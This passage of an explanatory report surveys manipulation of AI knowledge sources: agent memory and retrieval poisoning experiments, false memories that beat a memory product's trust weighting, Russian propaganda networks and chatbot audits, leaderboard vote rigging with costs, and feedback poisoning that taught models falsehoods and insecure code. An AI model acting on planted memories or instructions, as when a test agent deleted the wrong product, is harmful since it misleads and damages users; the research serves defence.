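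Patience also takes more effort for some manipulators than for others. The shipping site's owner can wait with little effort, but for someone promoting a restaurant, three years of honest reviewing would be far more work than posting a comment that works a third of the time. Most manipulation of AI answers is therefore probably quick and easy. Patience makes most sense on questions where good sources already exist, people check them, and one false answer is worth a lot. A state that wants its propaganda in chatbot answers faces the same choice between many quickly made pages and a few trusted ones.

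### Memories that act in later sessions

A retrieved page affects one answer, but an assistant with persistent memory can save what it read and use it again weeks later. Pulipaka and colleagues showed this with planted memories about the user, and some companies already try it with links that tell assistants to remember the company as trustworthy. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more dangerous the delay makes an attack.

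The researchers built 1,896 test cases and ran them on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly with simulated tools. In each delayed case, the agent came across hostile content while doing one task, and the harm could occur only during a later, harmless request. The content could survive in the conversation history, the agent's memory, or its skills, which are notes on how to do a type of task. For comparison, they also tried to cause the same harm within a single request. The table shows the average success rates.

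| What the attacker planted | Single request | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to get missing details from the user first | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

False information worked best in every kind of storage. A hidden instruction has to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for, whereas a false fact only has to make it apply the requested action to the wrong target. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deleted a different product because it used a product number the attacker had supplied earlier. When the same model met the false number within a single request, it asked for confirmation first.

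A planted memory that causes no harm at first can cause harm later. The researchers took the cases in which Qwen3.5-Plus had saved false information without causing harm and retested them in a new session. The share of saved falsehoods that had caused harm rose from 60.7% to 94.3%. With up to 20 interactions in between, the attack's success rate fell only from 68.5% to 63.1% through skills, but from 62.7% to 40.7% through conversation history. Nobody has yet run such a test over months of real use.

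The best of three defences checked both incoming content and anything the agent tried to save. It cut the average attack success rate across four models from 31.8% to 16.4%.

The shipping site's owner could also exploit memory by publishing the false port figure for a week, letting freight companies' assistants save it, and then posting a prompt correction. The correction would make the site look conscientious, but the assistants might go on using the old figure.

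### False memories that look like true ones

A memory system can screen content before saving it. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this defense on a memory product made by Karunanidhi's own company. The screening caught 83% of hidden instructions in a standard test, but it stopped none of the 360 false memories that Karunanidhi then planted, three for each of 120 questions. Each false memory was written as ordinary conversation. In one, a user asked how many Spotify playlists they had, and the assistant answered 15 when the correct number was 20.

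The false memories made up 1.2% of the stored content, but they cut the share of questions answered correctly from 85% to 30%. The attacker had the advantage of knowing the questions in advance. Still, a better filter of the same type probably wouldn't have helped, because only the facts in the false sentences were wrong. The filter would have needed access to the correct answer, 20, to reject "15 playlists".

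Giri and colleagues found the same limit in documents that a system retrieves. Their detector caught every planted instruction but missed every document in which they had only swapped a name or a number, the same kind of change as a false port figure. Each result rests on about 15 poisoned samples, so the true detection rate could be well below 100% for planted instructions and above zero for swapped details.

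If a system can't judge the content, it can consider where the content came from. The product gave each memory a trust value of 0.7 if it came from the user's own conversations and 0 if it came from an untrusted channel, such as a web page. It then ranked memories by a weighted sum, which in simplified form is:

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust)

With the product's standard weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, the trusted memory gets a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An untrusted memory outranks it if its similarity to the question is higher by more than 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories used the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect.

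Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the necessary advantage to 0.54. Correct answers recovered from 30% to 47.5%. But when there was no attack and the true answers had come through an untrusted channel, the same weights cut correct answers from 86% to 4%, because the system stopped using anything from the web when it had a moderately relevant memory from the user. An attacker could exploit that too, by getting accurate information labelled as untrusted.

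Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved material that can come from untrusted channels, instead of lowering that material's score. The system could then always read some untrusted material, but it would never make up most of what the system reads. Nobody has tested this yet, and it depends on content being correctly labelled as trusted or untrusted. For example, an agent that summarises a web page and saves the summary as its own note may cause untrusted content to be treated as trusted, without an attacker changing the label.

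The labels would do little to guard against the shipping site in any case. A freight company that has relied on the site's figures for three years might reasonably connect the site's data feed as a trusted channel. Under the stricter weights, the false port figure would then outrank a correct one from the dockworkers' blog unless the blog's similarity to the question exceeded the site's by more than 0.54.

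## Whether propaganda networks have shaped chatbot answers

The best-known alleged campaign to manipulate AI knowledge sources is that of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publish millions of articles a year but have very few readers. Many researchers think the articles are meant for AI systems. Tests of how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda have produced figures from 5% to about 70%, and much of the difference comes from how researchers designed the tests.

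### Millions of articles, few readers

The French government agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign disinformation campaigns, exposed the network in February 2024. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites in three groups. The largest group, 147 sites, the oldest dating from 2013, carried mostly harmless local news for places in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41 appeared in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and targeted Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. The last five began publishing in 2023 and targeted Western countries that supported Ukraine.

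The sites publish only copied material. Software takes text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translates it automatically. One article in French translated the name of Catherine Colonna, the foreign minister, as "The Column". In less than three months of 2023, the five Western sites published 152,464 articles.

EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reports that the network expanded within weeks of being exposed. By November 2025 it had about 182 domains across 74 countries, according to a count quoted by UTS (2025), an Australian university.

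The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, proposed the theory about AI in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), which argues that the network appears to be set up to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content. The group named this tactic LLM grooming and estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours. Few people were reading them: one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, and the network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers. The sites are hard to navigate, as Resilience Media notes, but easy for software to read. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, reports that the English site offers crawlers a full directory of its pages.

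All of this is consistent with propaganda aimed at machines, but also with cheaply made propaganda that failed to attract human readers. Ordinary websites also publish directories to help search engines. The oldest sites are almost a decade older than ChatGPT, and VIGINUM thought the network was optimising its pages for search engines in order to reach a wide audience.

Supporters of the theory often quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for his own fake local news sites, and propagandists have reasons, including their budgets, to exaggerate their influence. The operators' intentions may matter little to a chatbot's users, since a page written for people can mislead a chatbot just as well.

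### Why the audits disagree

Five audits report widely varying figures. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots for *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four the following month for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), partly to check NewsGuard's conclusion. Maristany de las Casas tested four for *Talking points* (2025), published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers two models. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) is the largest audit and covers five models.

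| Audit | Answers | Questions | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 15 false stories, each raised in three ways | Repeating the story, even with a caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | 15 questions, each in five languages | Citing a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
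| GDI | 256 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from news about Ukraine | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The wording of the questions has a large effect on the answers. NewsGuard asked about each story once neutrally, once as if it were true, and once as someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. A third of the answers were therefore responses to this last type of question. NewsGuard's report doesn't give separate results for the three types, although one of its authors told DW that even the neutral questions produced some misinformation.

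Maristany de las Casas also used three styles of question, but reported the results for each separately. Chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion. The overall figure of 18% gives each style equal weight. If 90% of real questions were neutral, 9% biased and 1% malicious, the overall figure would be about 12%.

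The choice of topics matters even more. GDI deliberately asked about claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites and almost nowhere else, such as Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Greene and Shapiro included ordinary questions about Ukraine, and models agreed with Kremlin narratives less often on those than on questions taken from propaganda. Both results can be right, because GDI measured how chatbots behave in the worst conditions and Greene and Shapiro covered a much wider range.

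The researchers also disagreed about what counts as a failure. When GDI asked about Volnoye, Claude answered that Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI's 70% includes this answer because it repeats the claim, though many people would call it a good answer. Counting only claims presented as true lowers the rate to about 20% of Claude's answers and 34% of those from Mistral's model. ISD's measure has a different problem, because an answer may quote the Russian state broadcaster RT accurately to explain Moscow's position.

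NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues differ much less on how often chatbots cited Pravda. NewsGuard found links to Pravda stories in 56 of 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues found references to Pravda sites in 34 of 416 (8%). Only four of those 34 answers used Pravda to support a false claim, although about a third of the others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

NewsGuard's headline also attributes more influence to the Pravda network than its figures support. About 151 answers repeated a false story, and at least 95 of those did not link to a Pravda article. Some of the 95 came from the two chatbots that never cite sources, so they may still have drawn on Pravda. But the network only republishes other people's material, so the chatbots could have found the same stories elsewhere.

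The same uncertainty affects a smaller test in Armenia. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) describes fake videos in which rock stars from Megadeth and Cradle of Filth criticised the prime minister. Months later, chatbots said in 11 of 24 answers that internationally known artists had criticised him. But Claude's main example in one answer was a different singer, Serj Tankian of System of a Down, so the videos may not have influenced that answer.

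Greene and Shapiro blame the earlier high figures mainly on a lack of scale. But a small sample makes a figure less precise, which can make it too low as well as too high, so the selection of questions is probably a better explanation. Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers by asking the same 13 questions 32 times each. If they had replaced one question that every chatbot handled well with one that every chatbot got wrong, their figure would have risen from 5% to almost 13%.

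### Data voids and the people who fill them

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain the Pravda references better than grooming does. All 34 references came in response to narrow questions, mostly about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would have turned up across all kinds of questions.

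This is good evidence that the network hasn't changed what chatbots say about the war in general. It is weaker evidence against manipulation of retrieval, because an obscure site can appear in search results only where it has little competition. VIGINUM saw the same pattern in ordinary Google searches in 2023, when the network's French site ranked far from the top for "France Ukraine" but first for "leader palestine syndicate".

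Alyukov and colleagues accept that a propagandist could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Copying everything might still be an efficient way to fill voids without having to find them, since at 10,000 articles a day, some will match a question that nobody else has answered. Nobody outside the network knows whether its operators copy everything for this reason.

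Inventing an event also creates a data void. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, but six of them repeated the story as fact. Newspapers don't normally report that a president hasn't banned an app, so until a fact-checker responds, the only pages on the subject are the false ones.

The two explanations are therefore compatible, since a data void is a weakness anyone can exploit and manipulation is one way to do it. But they suggest different remedies. A search company can block a propagandist's sites, while filling a void requires somebody to publish accurate pages.

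GDI tested blocking by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and comparing 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers without the list and one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is small, but the claims seem to have had other ways of reaching the model. NewsGuard had warned of this, because the sources that Pravda copies would still be online.

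For *LLM grooming, measured*, a study of Latvia's 2026 election, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network can't explain these results, because it accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Data voids can't explain them either, because the citations appeared most often on well-documented topics. The answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told users that a source was connected to a state.

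The most likely cause is that a question in Russian leads the search to Russian-language pages, many of them from large state outlets. The researchers found a similar pattern in Sweden, where 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited such sources. Language can also affect how the model itself handles disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four open models built on the same base and adapted for different linguistic communities. The one adapted for Ukrainian users was the least resistant to Russian disinformation when the questions were in Russian.

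### One source made to look like many

A much smaller Russian operation may have relied less on the number of its pages than on how well they appeared to fit together. *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), a study for the British think tank Demos, examines the Foundation to Battle Injustice. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the business of getting a client's material into AI answers. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it.

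The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and questioned five models about them in English, German and French. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's aim by endorsing a claim or uncritically treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% engaged with the claims without warning the user about the source, and 52% rejected or debunked them. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that, in one of the worst answers, GPT-4.1 Mini cited the foundation as evidence that processed human flesh was being sent to Ukrainian warehouses.

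The first two figures together do not show that the operation succeeded almost half the time, because someone who gets an answer without a warning knows too little about the source but may not have been told anything false. The researchers also chose unusually lurid claims. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 Mini was a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral said the study had tested its raw model, not its finished product, so ordinary users may see different results.

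The models cited the operation's content through 437 different links, on a group of sites that reinforced one another. Miller calls this synthetic laundering, because a claim from one organisation appears to have support from many. A simple calculation shows why this could be effective. Suppose a news site is three times as likely to publish a true claim as a false one. Each independent report then triples the odds that the claim is true, so one report turns even odds into 3 to 1, and five turn them into 243 to 1. If four of the five sites copied the first, the odds should still be only 3 to 1.

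Language models don't do this calculation explicitly, but repetition can sway them too, as Schuster and colleagues found. 

Copied articles can also gain credibility from the sites that cite or republish them. VIGINUM found that someone had added two articles from Pravda's French site to a French Wikipedia page the day after the page was created. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors steadily used Pravda sites as sources, which could let in material from sanctioned outlets such as RT. In ISD's test, ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani website's copy of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, which a filter that blocked RT's own address would have missed.

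To count such reports correctly, an AI system would have to know which sites copy from each other or have the same owner.

### Weights, readers and time

The four best-known audits, by NewsGuard, Alyukov and colleagues, ISD and Demos, recorded chatbots' answers, which may reflect retrieval rather than training. None of them measured whether propaganda had changed a model's weights.

DFRLab looked for evidence in training data instead. It found roughly 40,000 pages of English-language Pravda content in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A single monthly release of Common Crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in the same release, they would make up 0.002% of it. That is close to the smallest proportion of planted comments that Graf and colleagues tested, which barely changed their largest model's preferences after tuning. Pravda's effect could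 be larger on obscure subjects, which fewer other sources cover, or smaller if developers filter out most of its pages.

DFRLab predicts that the material will almost certainly skew future models, but it couldn't test this because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab did get the model to reproduce, almost word for word, an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It couldn't do the same with articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. A model therefore doesn't necessarily memorise text that is in the archive.

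The best evidence that state propaganda can shape chatbot answers through training data comes from research on China's official media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found matches with state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language text in a public training dataset. After the researchers trained a Llama 2 model further on 6,400 such documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. In a separate test of commercial models, human judges rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons.

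That second result has other possible explanations, since the researchers couldn't see how the commercial models were trained. The experiment with Llama does show cause and effect, but the model received the propaganda in a concentrated dose. These findings don't show that Pravda has the same influence, because China's state media publish openly and dominate much of the writing about politics in Chinese, while Pravda's English articles compete with most of the world's press.

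The audits also didn't measure effects on readers. Researchers chose the questions, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how often real users ask anything similar. Someone who asks a leading question about Ukraine may already believe the false story, and the answer may then only reinforce that belief. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would at least show how many people could have seen such answers.

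Comparing the audits can't establish a trend either. NewsGuard found 33% and Alyukov and colleagues found 5% less than two months later, but they used different sets of questions and different scoring. Five of the 13 questions in the later audit came from NewsGuard's report, so the companies had had time to respond, and pages debunking those stories had had time to appear. Measuring change would require putting the same questions to the same services repeatedly and recording when each company replaced its model.

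The Latvian study comes closer to this. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found no increase in citations of hostile sources before the election, when a campaign timed for the vote should have become visible. They concluded that the assistants' normal retrieval practices mattered more than coordinated interference. This finding from one election doesn't rule out a timed campaign elsewhere, or one that used sources the researchers hadn't classified as hostile.

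### Volume without a track record

The Pravda network has lasted for years, but its operators never tried to earn trust for its Western sites. The German one published 1,687 articles on its second day. The Foundation to Battle Injustice has a longer history, but it relies on looking like a human rights group, as the International Burke Institute relied on looking like a think tank. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked Russian plans that also involve fake think tanks and imitations of Wikipedia, which, like the other methods, manufacture or borrow credibility.

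The network's oldest sites are a partial exception, since some published mostly harmless news about festivals and sports for years. That could have been preparation for later propaganda, or just a cheap way to run local news sites. The Western sites used new addresses, so they would have gained little from the older sites' history either way.

Developers can exclude a network like this by listing its addresses, at least until it registers new ones. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, from its training data. The shipping site would not be on any such list. The audits would miss it too, because they all start from claims or sources already identified as suspect. An auditor could ask a chatbot about the port, receive the false figure with a link to a site that has been right for three years, and mark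 the answer correct.

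## Manipulated ratings and reputation scores

An AI system can't reread three years of port statistics before it answers a question. If it considers the shipping site's track record at all, it usually relies on a reputation signal, such as a 98% accuracy rating. An attacker can manipulate that signal without changing the track record itself.

An AI system might rank data sources by readers' votes. If the owner of a shipping site used 200 fake accounts to vote against a dockworkers' blog, the blog would drop in the ranking even though its figures were all still correct. Someone who audited the blog would find nothing to explain its low rating. The evidence would be in the voters' accounts, which might all have been created in the same week and have rated nothing else.

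A model can also gain credit from genuine votes cast for a different version of it. In 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model on LMArena, a website that ranks models by public vote, and it came second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta labelled this version experimental, but many users assumed it was the same as the public release. The public release lacked the tuned version's expressive style and emojis.

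### Tricks from online markets

Researchers studied attacks on ratings in online shops and file-sharing networks long before AI assistants existed. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) showed that sellers could defeat several proposed trust systems just by choosing when to sell honestly and when to cheat.

A seller can earn a high rating by delivering cheap items, then use it to cheat buyers of expensive ones. Suppose a seller delivers 990 phone cases at $10 each, then takes payment for ten laptops at $2,000 each and never sends them. With 990 good ratings out of 1,000, the seller has a 99% positive score. But customers paid $9,900 for the phone cases and $20,000 for the laptops, so two-thirds of their money went on goods that never arrived. A laptop buyer who trusts the score would estimate a 1% risk of being cheated, even though the seller cheats every laptop buyer.

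Weighting each rating by price would cut the seller's score to 33%, but only after the laptop buyers had complained. Until then, the score would be perfect with or without weighting. Separate scores for each price range would help more, because buyers could see that the seller had never delivered a laptop. The shipping site may have a similar gap in its record if no large contract has yet depended on its figures, since a patient deceiver would wait for such a contract.

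Bad ratings also arrive late. If customers wait two weeks for a parcel before they complain, a seller who takes 50 orders a day can cheat 700 people before the score drops. The delay could be longer for the shipping site. If the port authority publishes its own annual count four months later, the freight buyer may already have signed the contract.

Sellers who want to stay in business can alternate between good and bad conduct. If a market suspends anyone whose score falls below 95%, a seller with 10,000 good ratings can cheat 526 customers without being suspended. If the market counts only the latest 100 ratings, the limit falls to five, but the seller can then behave well for 100 sales and cheat five more people.

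A seller with a ruined score can open a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that when new names are free, a community has to make newcomers earn its trust, which also burdens honest newcomers. The shipping site's owner would lose three years of credibility by starting again, while a propagandist with a week-old website would lose almost nothing.

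In a Sybil attack, one person uses false identities to pose as many independent people. A seller might use false accounts to buy from himself and leave good reviews. One defence is to give more weight to raters with good reputations. EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, starts from a few members known to be honest and passes trust outward from them. A hundred new accounts that praise only each other then count for almost nothing, so the attacker must first earn a reputation for them. AI agents that score one another are open to the same attacks.

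### Vote rigging on model leaderboards

Model leaderboards have given researchers millions of real votes to experiment with. On LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena and is now just Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a model with score a beats a model with score b with this probability:

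P = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Some leaderboards rank AI models by finding the scores that best fit all the votes. A high rank brings a model publicity and users, so its developer has a reason to cheat. Someone with worse intentions might also have a reason to cheat. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) treats leaderboards as a way to get people to adopt a model with hidden harmful behaviour.

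The site hides models' names to stop people from simply voting for their favourite, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that a simple program could recognise a chosen model from the words in its answers, usually with more than 95% accuracy. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 dishonest votes. The attacker would have needed 206,000 prompts to cast them, because the site picks models almost at random and the target appears in only some of the match-ups. Moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took 381 votes. Without any defences, the main expense would have been about $440 to build the recognition program.

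An attacker can raise a target model's rank by voting in matches where the target doesn't appear. If the target has often beaten model C, a false vote for C in another match raises C's score, which makes the target's wins over C count for more. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that a few hundred votes of this kind could be enough to improve a model's rank. In one test, the target rose five or six places without appearing in any of the new matches.

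Voters can manipulate a leaderboard without lying about which answer is better. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a public set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when they added matches with prompts in Hungarian, a language in which it did relatively well. Anyone could do this by writing prompts in Hungarian and honestly choosing the better answer each time, so a check for dishonest voters would not detect it.

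Entering extra models can also change the ranking, because a model's rank largely reflects its average win rate, which depends on its opponents. Suppose models A and B each win 60% of their matches against ten others, but A beats one of those opponents 80% of the time and B beats it only 50%. Adding ten copies of that opponent raises A's average to 70% and lowers B's to 55%, although neither model has changed. In the simulations, adding models moved one model from 19th place to 4th. Combining this with slanted prompts moved one model up 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

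Larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate, because the number of added matches needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size. Fleisig and colleagues found this by adding up to 10,000 matches, or about 10% of the total. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same effect there might take 500,000 added votes. Small changes near the top can be much easier, because leading models often have almost equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing as few as 0.003% of the votes can change the order at the top.

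### Making the votes harder to rig

Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no real attempts to rig its ranking, though a careful attempt might go unnoticed. It worked with them on countermeasures. The policy LMArena (2025) published that May lists automatic bot checks on every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a delay before each new ranking so that staff can deal with problems. It also describes plans for optional logins. The policy Arena (2026) published the following April no longer lists such defences, though the site may still use them.

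Most of these measures make an attack more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimated that if the site rejected every repeated prompt, an attacker would have to spend about $2.20 per prompt to train the recognition program. At that price, the 206,000 prompts needed to move the fifth-ranked model to first place would cost about $450,000 instead of $440. LMArena's 2025 policy was much weaker because it filtered only the most overused prompts. A developer promoting its own model could still avoid most of the cost by logging the model's answers or adding a hidden watermark to them.

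Recognition programs have also improved. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained one that needed about 19% fewer interactions than earlier programs to produce the same rise in rank.

Another defence is to look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Min and colleagues found that this caught their attack at first, but when the attacker made about 20% of the votes normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect on the ranking. The normal votes served the same purpose as the shipping site's accurate figures.

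Fleisig and colleagues suggest changing the formula so that wins by weak models count for less. With this change, the largest gain from adding extra models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. To counter slanted prompts, they also suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions would count no more than a few.

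None of this prevents a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If ten versions are equally good, one will score highest by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million matches and reported that an undisclosed policy had let a small group of developers do this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's claims. Arena's 2026 policy allows all developers to test several versions privately, but marks a score from private testing as preliminary until the public model has collected enough new votes. That should remove most of the benefit of luck. It also addresses the Llama 4 problem, because voters then judge the model that people can use.

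### Upvotes that teach a falsehood

Ratings can also change the model itself. Many assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers may use the clicks to train later versions to give more of the answers people liked. A user can't write the assistant's answers, so rating them seems to give an attacker little control.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on models trained on user feedback. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the answer whenever it is false. Training on that feedback makes the model more likely to produce the false statement. The random choice matters because the model must sometimes produce the false statement for anyone to upvote it, but training would change little if it always did.

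In one test, the researchers tried to teach a small open model, Zephyr-7B, the false claim that an animal called a "wag" lives in African jungles. They trained it on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. On multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false claim 5% of the time before the training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a wag?" in the poisoned prompts. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who ran only that test would not have noticed the attack.

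The researchers also planted false financial news, such as a large fall in share prices. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned examples.

The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At the doses used in most tests, it went back to its earlier answers, both about wags and about the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The effect was also far smaller with a different training method, at about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers.

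Insecure code was an exception. After training with 200 poisoned examples, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it something new. If so, an attacker would struggle to plant the false port figure through upvotes, but might have more success making a model favour one well-known shipping site over another.

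The researchers simulated all the feedback in these experiments and didn't test the filters that commercial developers may apply. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), a study of how people rate false answers, suggests one such filter, in which the developer records how often each user prefers a truthful answer and gives more weight to feedback from reliable users. This would reduce the influence of a new account that upvotes only claims about wags. But an attacker could first rate a few hundred easy answers honestly, and the developer would then give extra weight to the attacker's later upvotes for false claims.

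### Links that tell an assistant whom to trust

An assistant's memory may contain reputation signals, such as a note that a certain website is reliable. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies had used "Summarize with AI" buttons to try to write such notes themselves, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. One prompt was meant to save a full sales pitch, and another promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site's. Free tools, including a ready-made software package, let website owners add such buttons with little effort.

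The 50 prompts that Microsoft counted were attempts, and it didn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the notes, or whether any later recommendation changed. Its example of a finance chief who spends millions on the wrong supplier after clicking such a button is hypothetical. The count could be too low, because it covers only links that appeared in email traffic.

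The prompts are fairly easy to find, since they all contained phrases like "remember" or "as a trusted source", and Microsoft published search queries for security teams. The shipping site's owner wouldn't need such a prompt, because a satisfied freight buyer might give the assistant the same instruction, and there would be no reason for a filter to block it.

### The Wikipedia candidate with 123 supporters

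A good reputation can also bring power on collaborative websites. Wikipedia's administrators can delete pages, block other editors and restrict who may edit an article. Volunteers choose them in public discussions, largely based on their past work.

In October 2021, an editor called Eostrix ran to become a Wikipedia administrator. The account was two years old and had made 22,000 edits, according to Wikipedia's *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021). Eostrix had asked for a nomination earlier that year, but an experienced administrator had advised getting more practice first. Eostrix did so, and the administrator then praised the candidate's calm manner and flawless reports of rule-breaking. When accepting the nomination, Eostrix said they had no other accounts.

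Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a group of elected editors who handle serious disputes, stopped a vote on making Eostrix an administrator when the count was 123 in favor, 1 against, and 2 neutral. The committee had concluded that Eostrix was a false identity of Icewhiz, a banned editor. In *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded*, Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues (2021) quote a committee member, Beeblebrox, who said the attempt would probably have worked if one colleague hadn't pursued the suspicion for a long time.

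The evidence against Eostrix is mostly secret, so outsiders can't check who was behind the account, and the committee's decision wasn't unanimous. Members of a discussion site pointed out that Eostrix and Icewhiz made the same rare mistake, writing "all be it" for "albeit". Icewhiz refused to confirm or deny running Eostrix, and someone claiming to be Eostrix denied the accusation. The account certainly won overwhelming support, but nobody knows what it would have done as an administrator.

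The signals that impressed voters were weaker than they looked. One editor calculated that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles, and that Eostrix had made 1,429 of those without automated tools. At two minutes each, those 1,429 edits would take about 48 hours, although the other edits took time too. Several early supporters said they were relying partly or entirely on the nominators' judgement, so the 123 votes were not all independent checks.

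Some editors proposed checking every candidate's technical data, such as internet addresses, for links to other accounts. Others replied that this wouldn't have exposed Eostrix. A careful person can use a different connection and device for each account.

### Earning a vote on Community Notes

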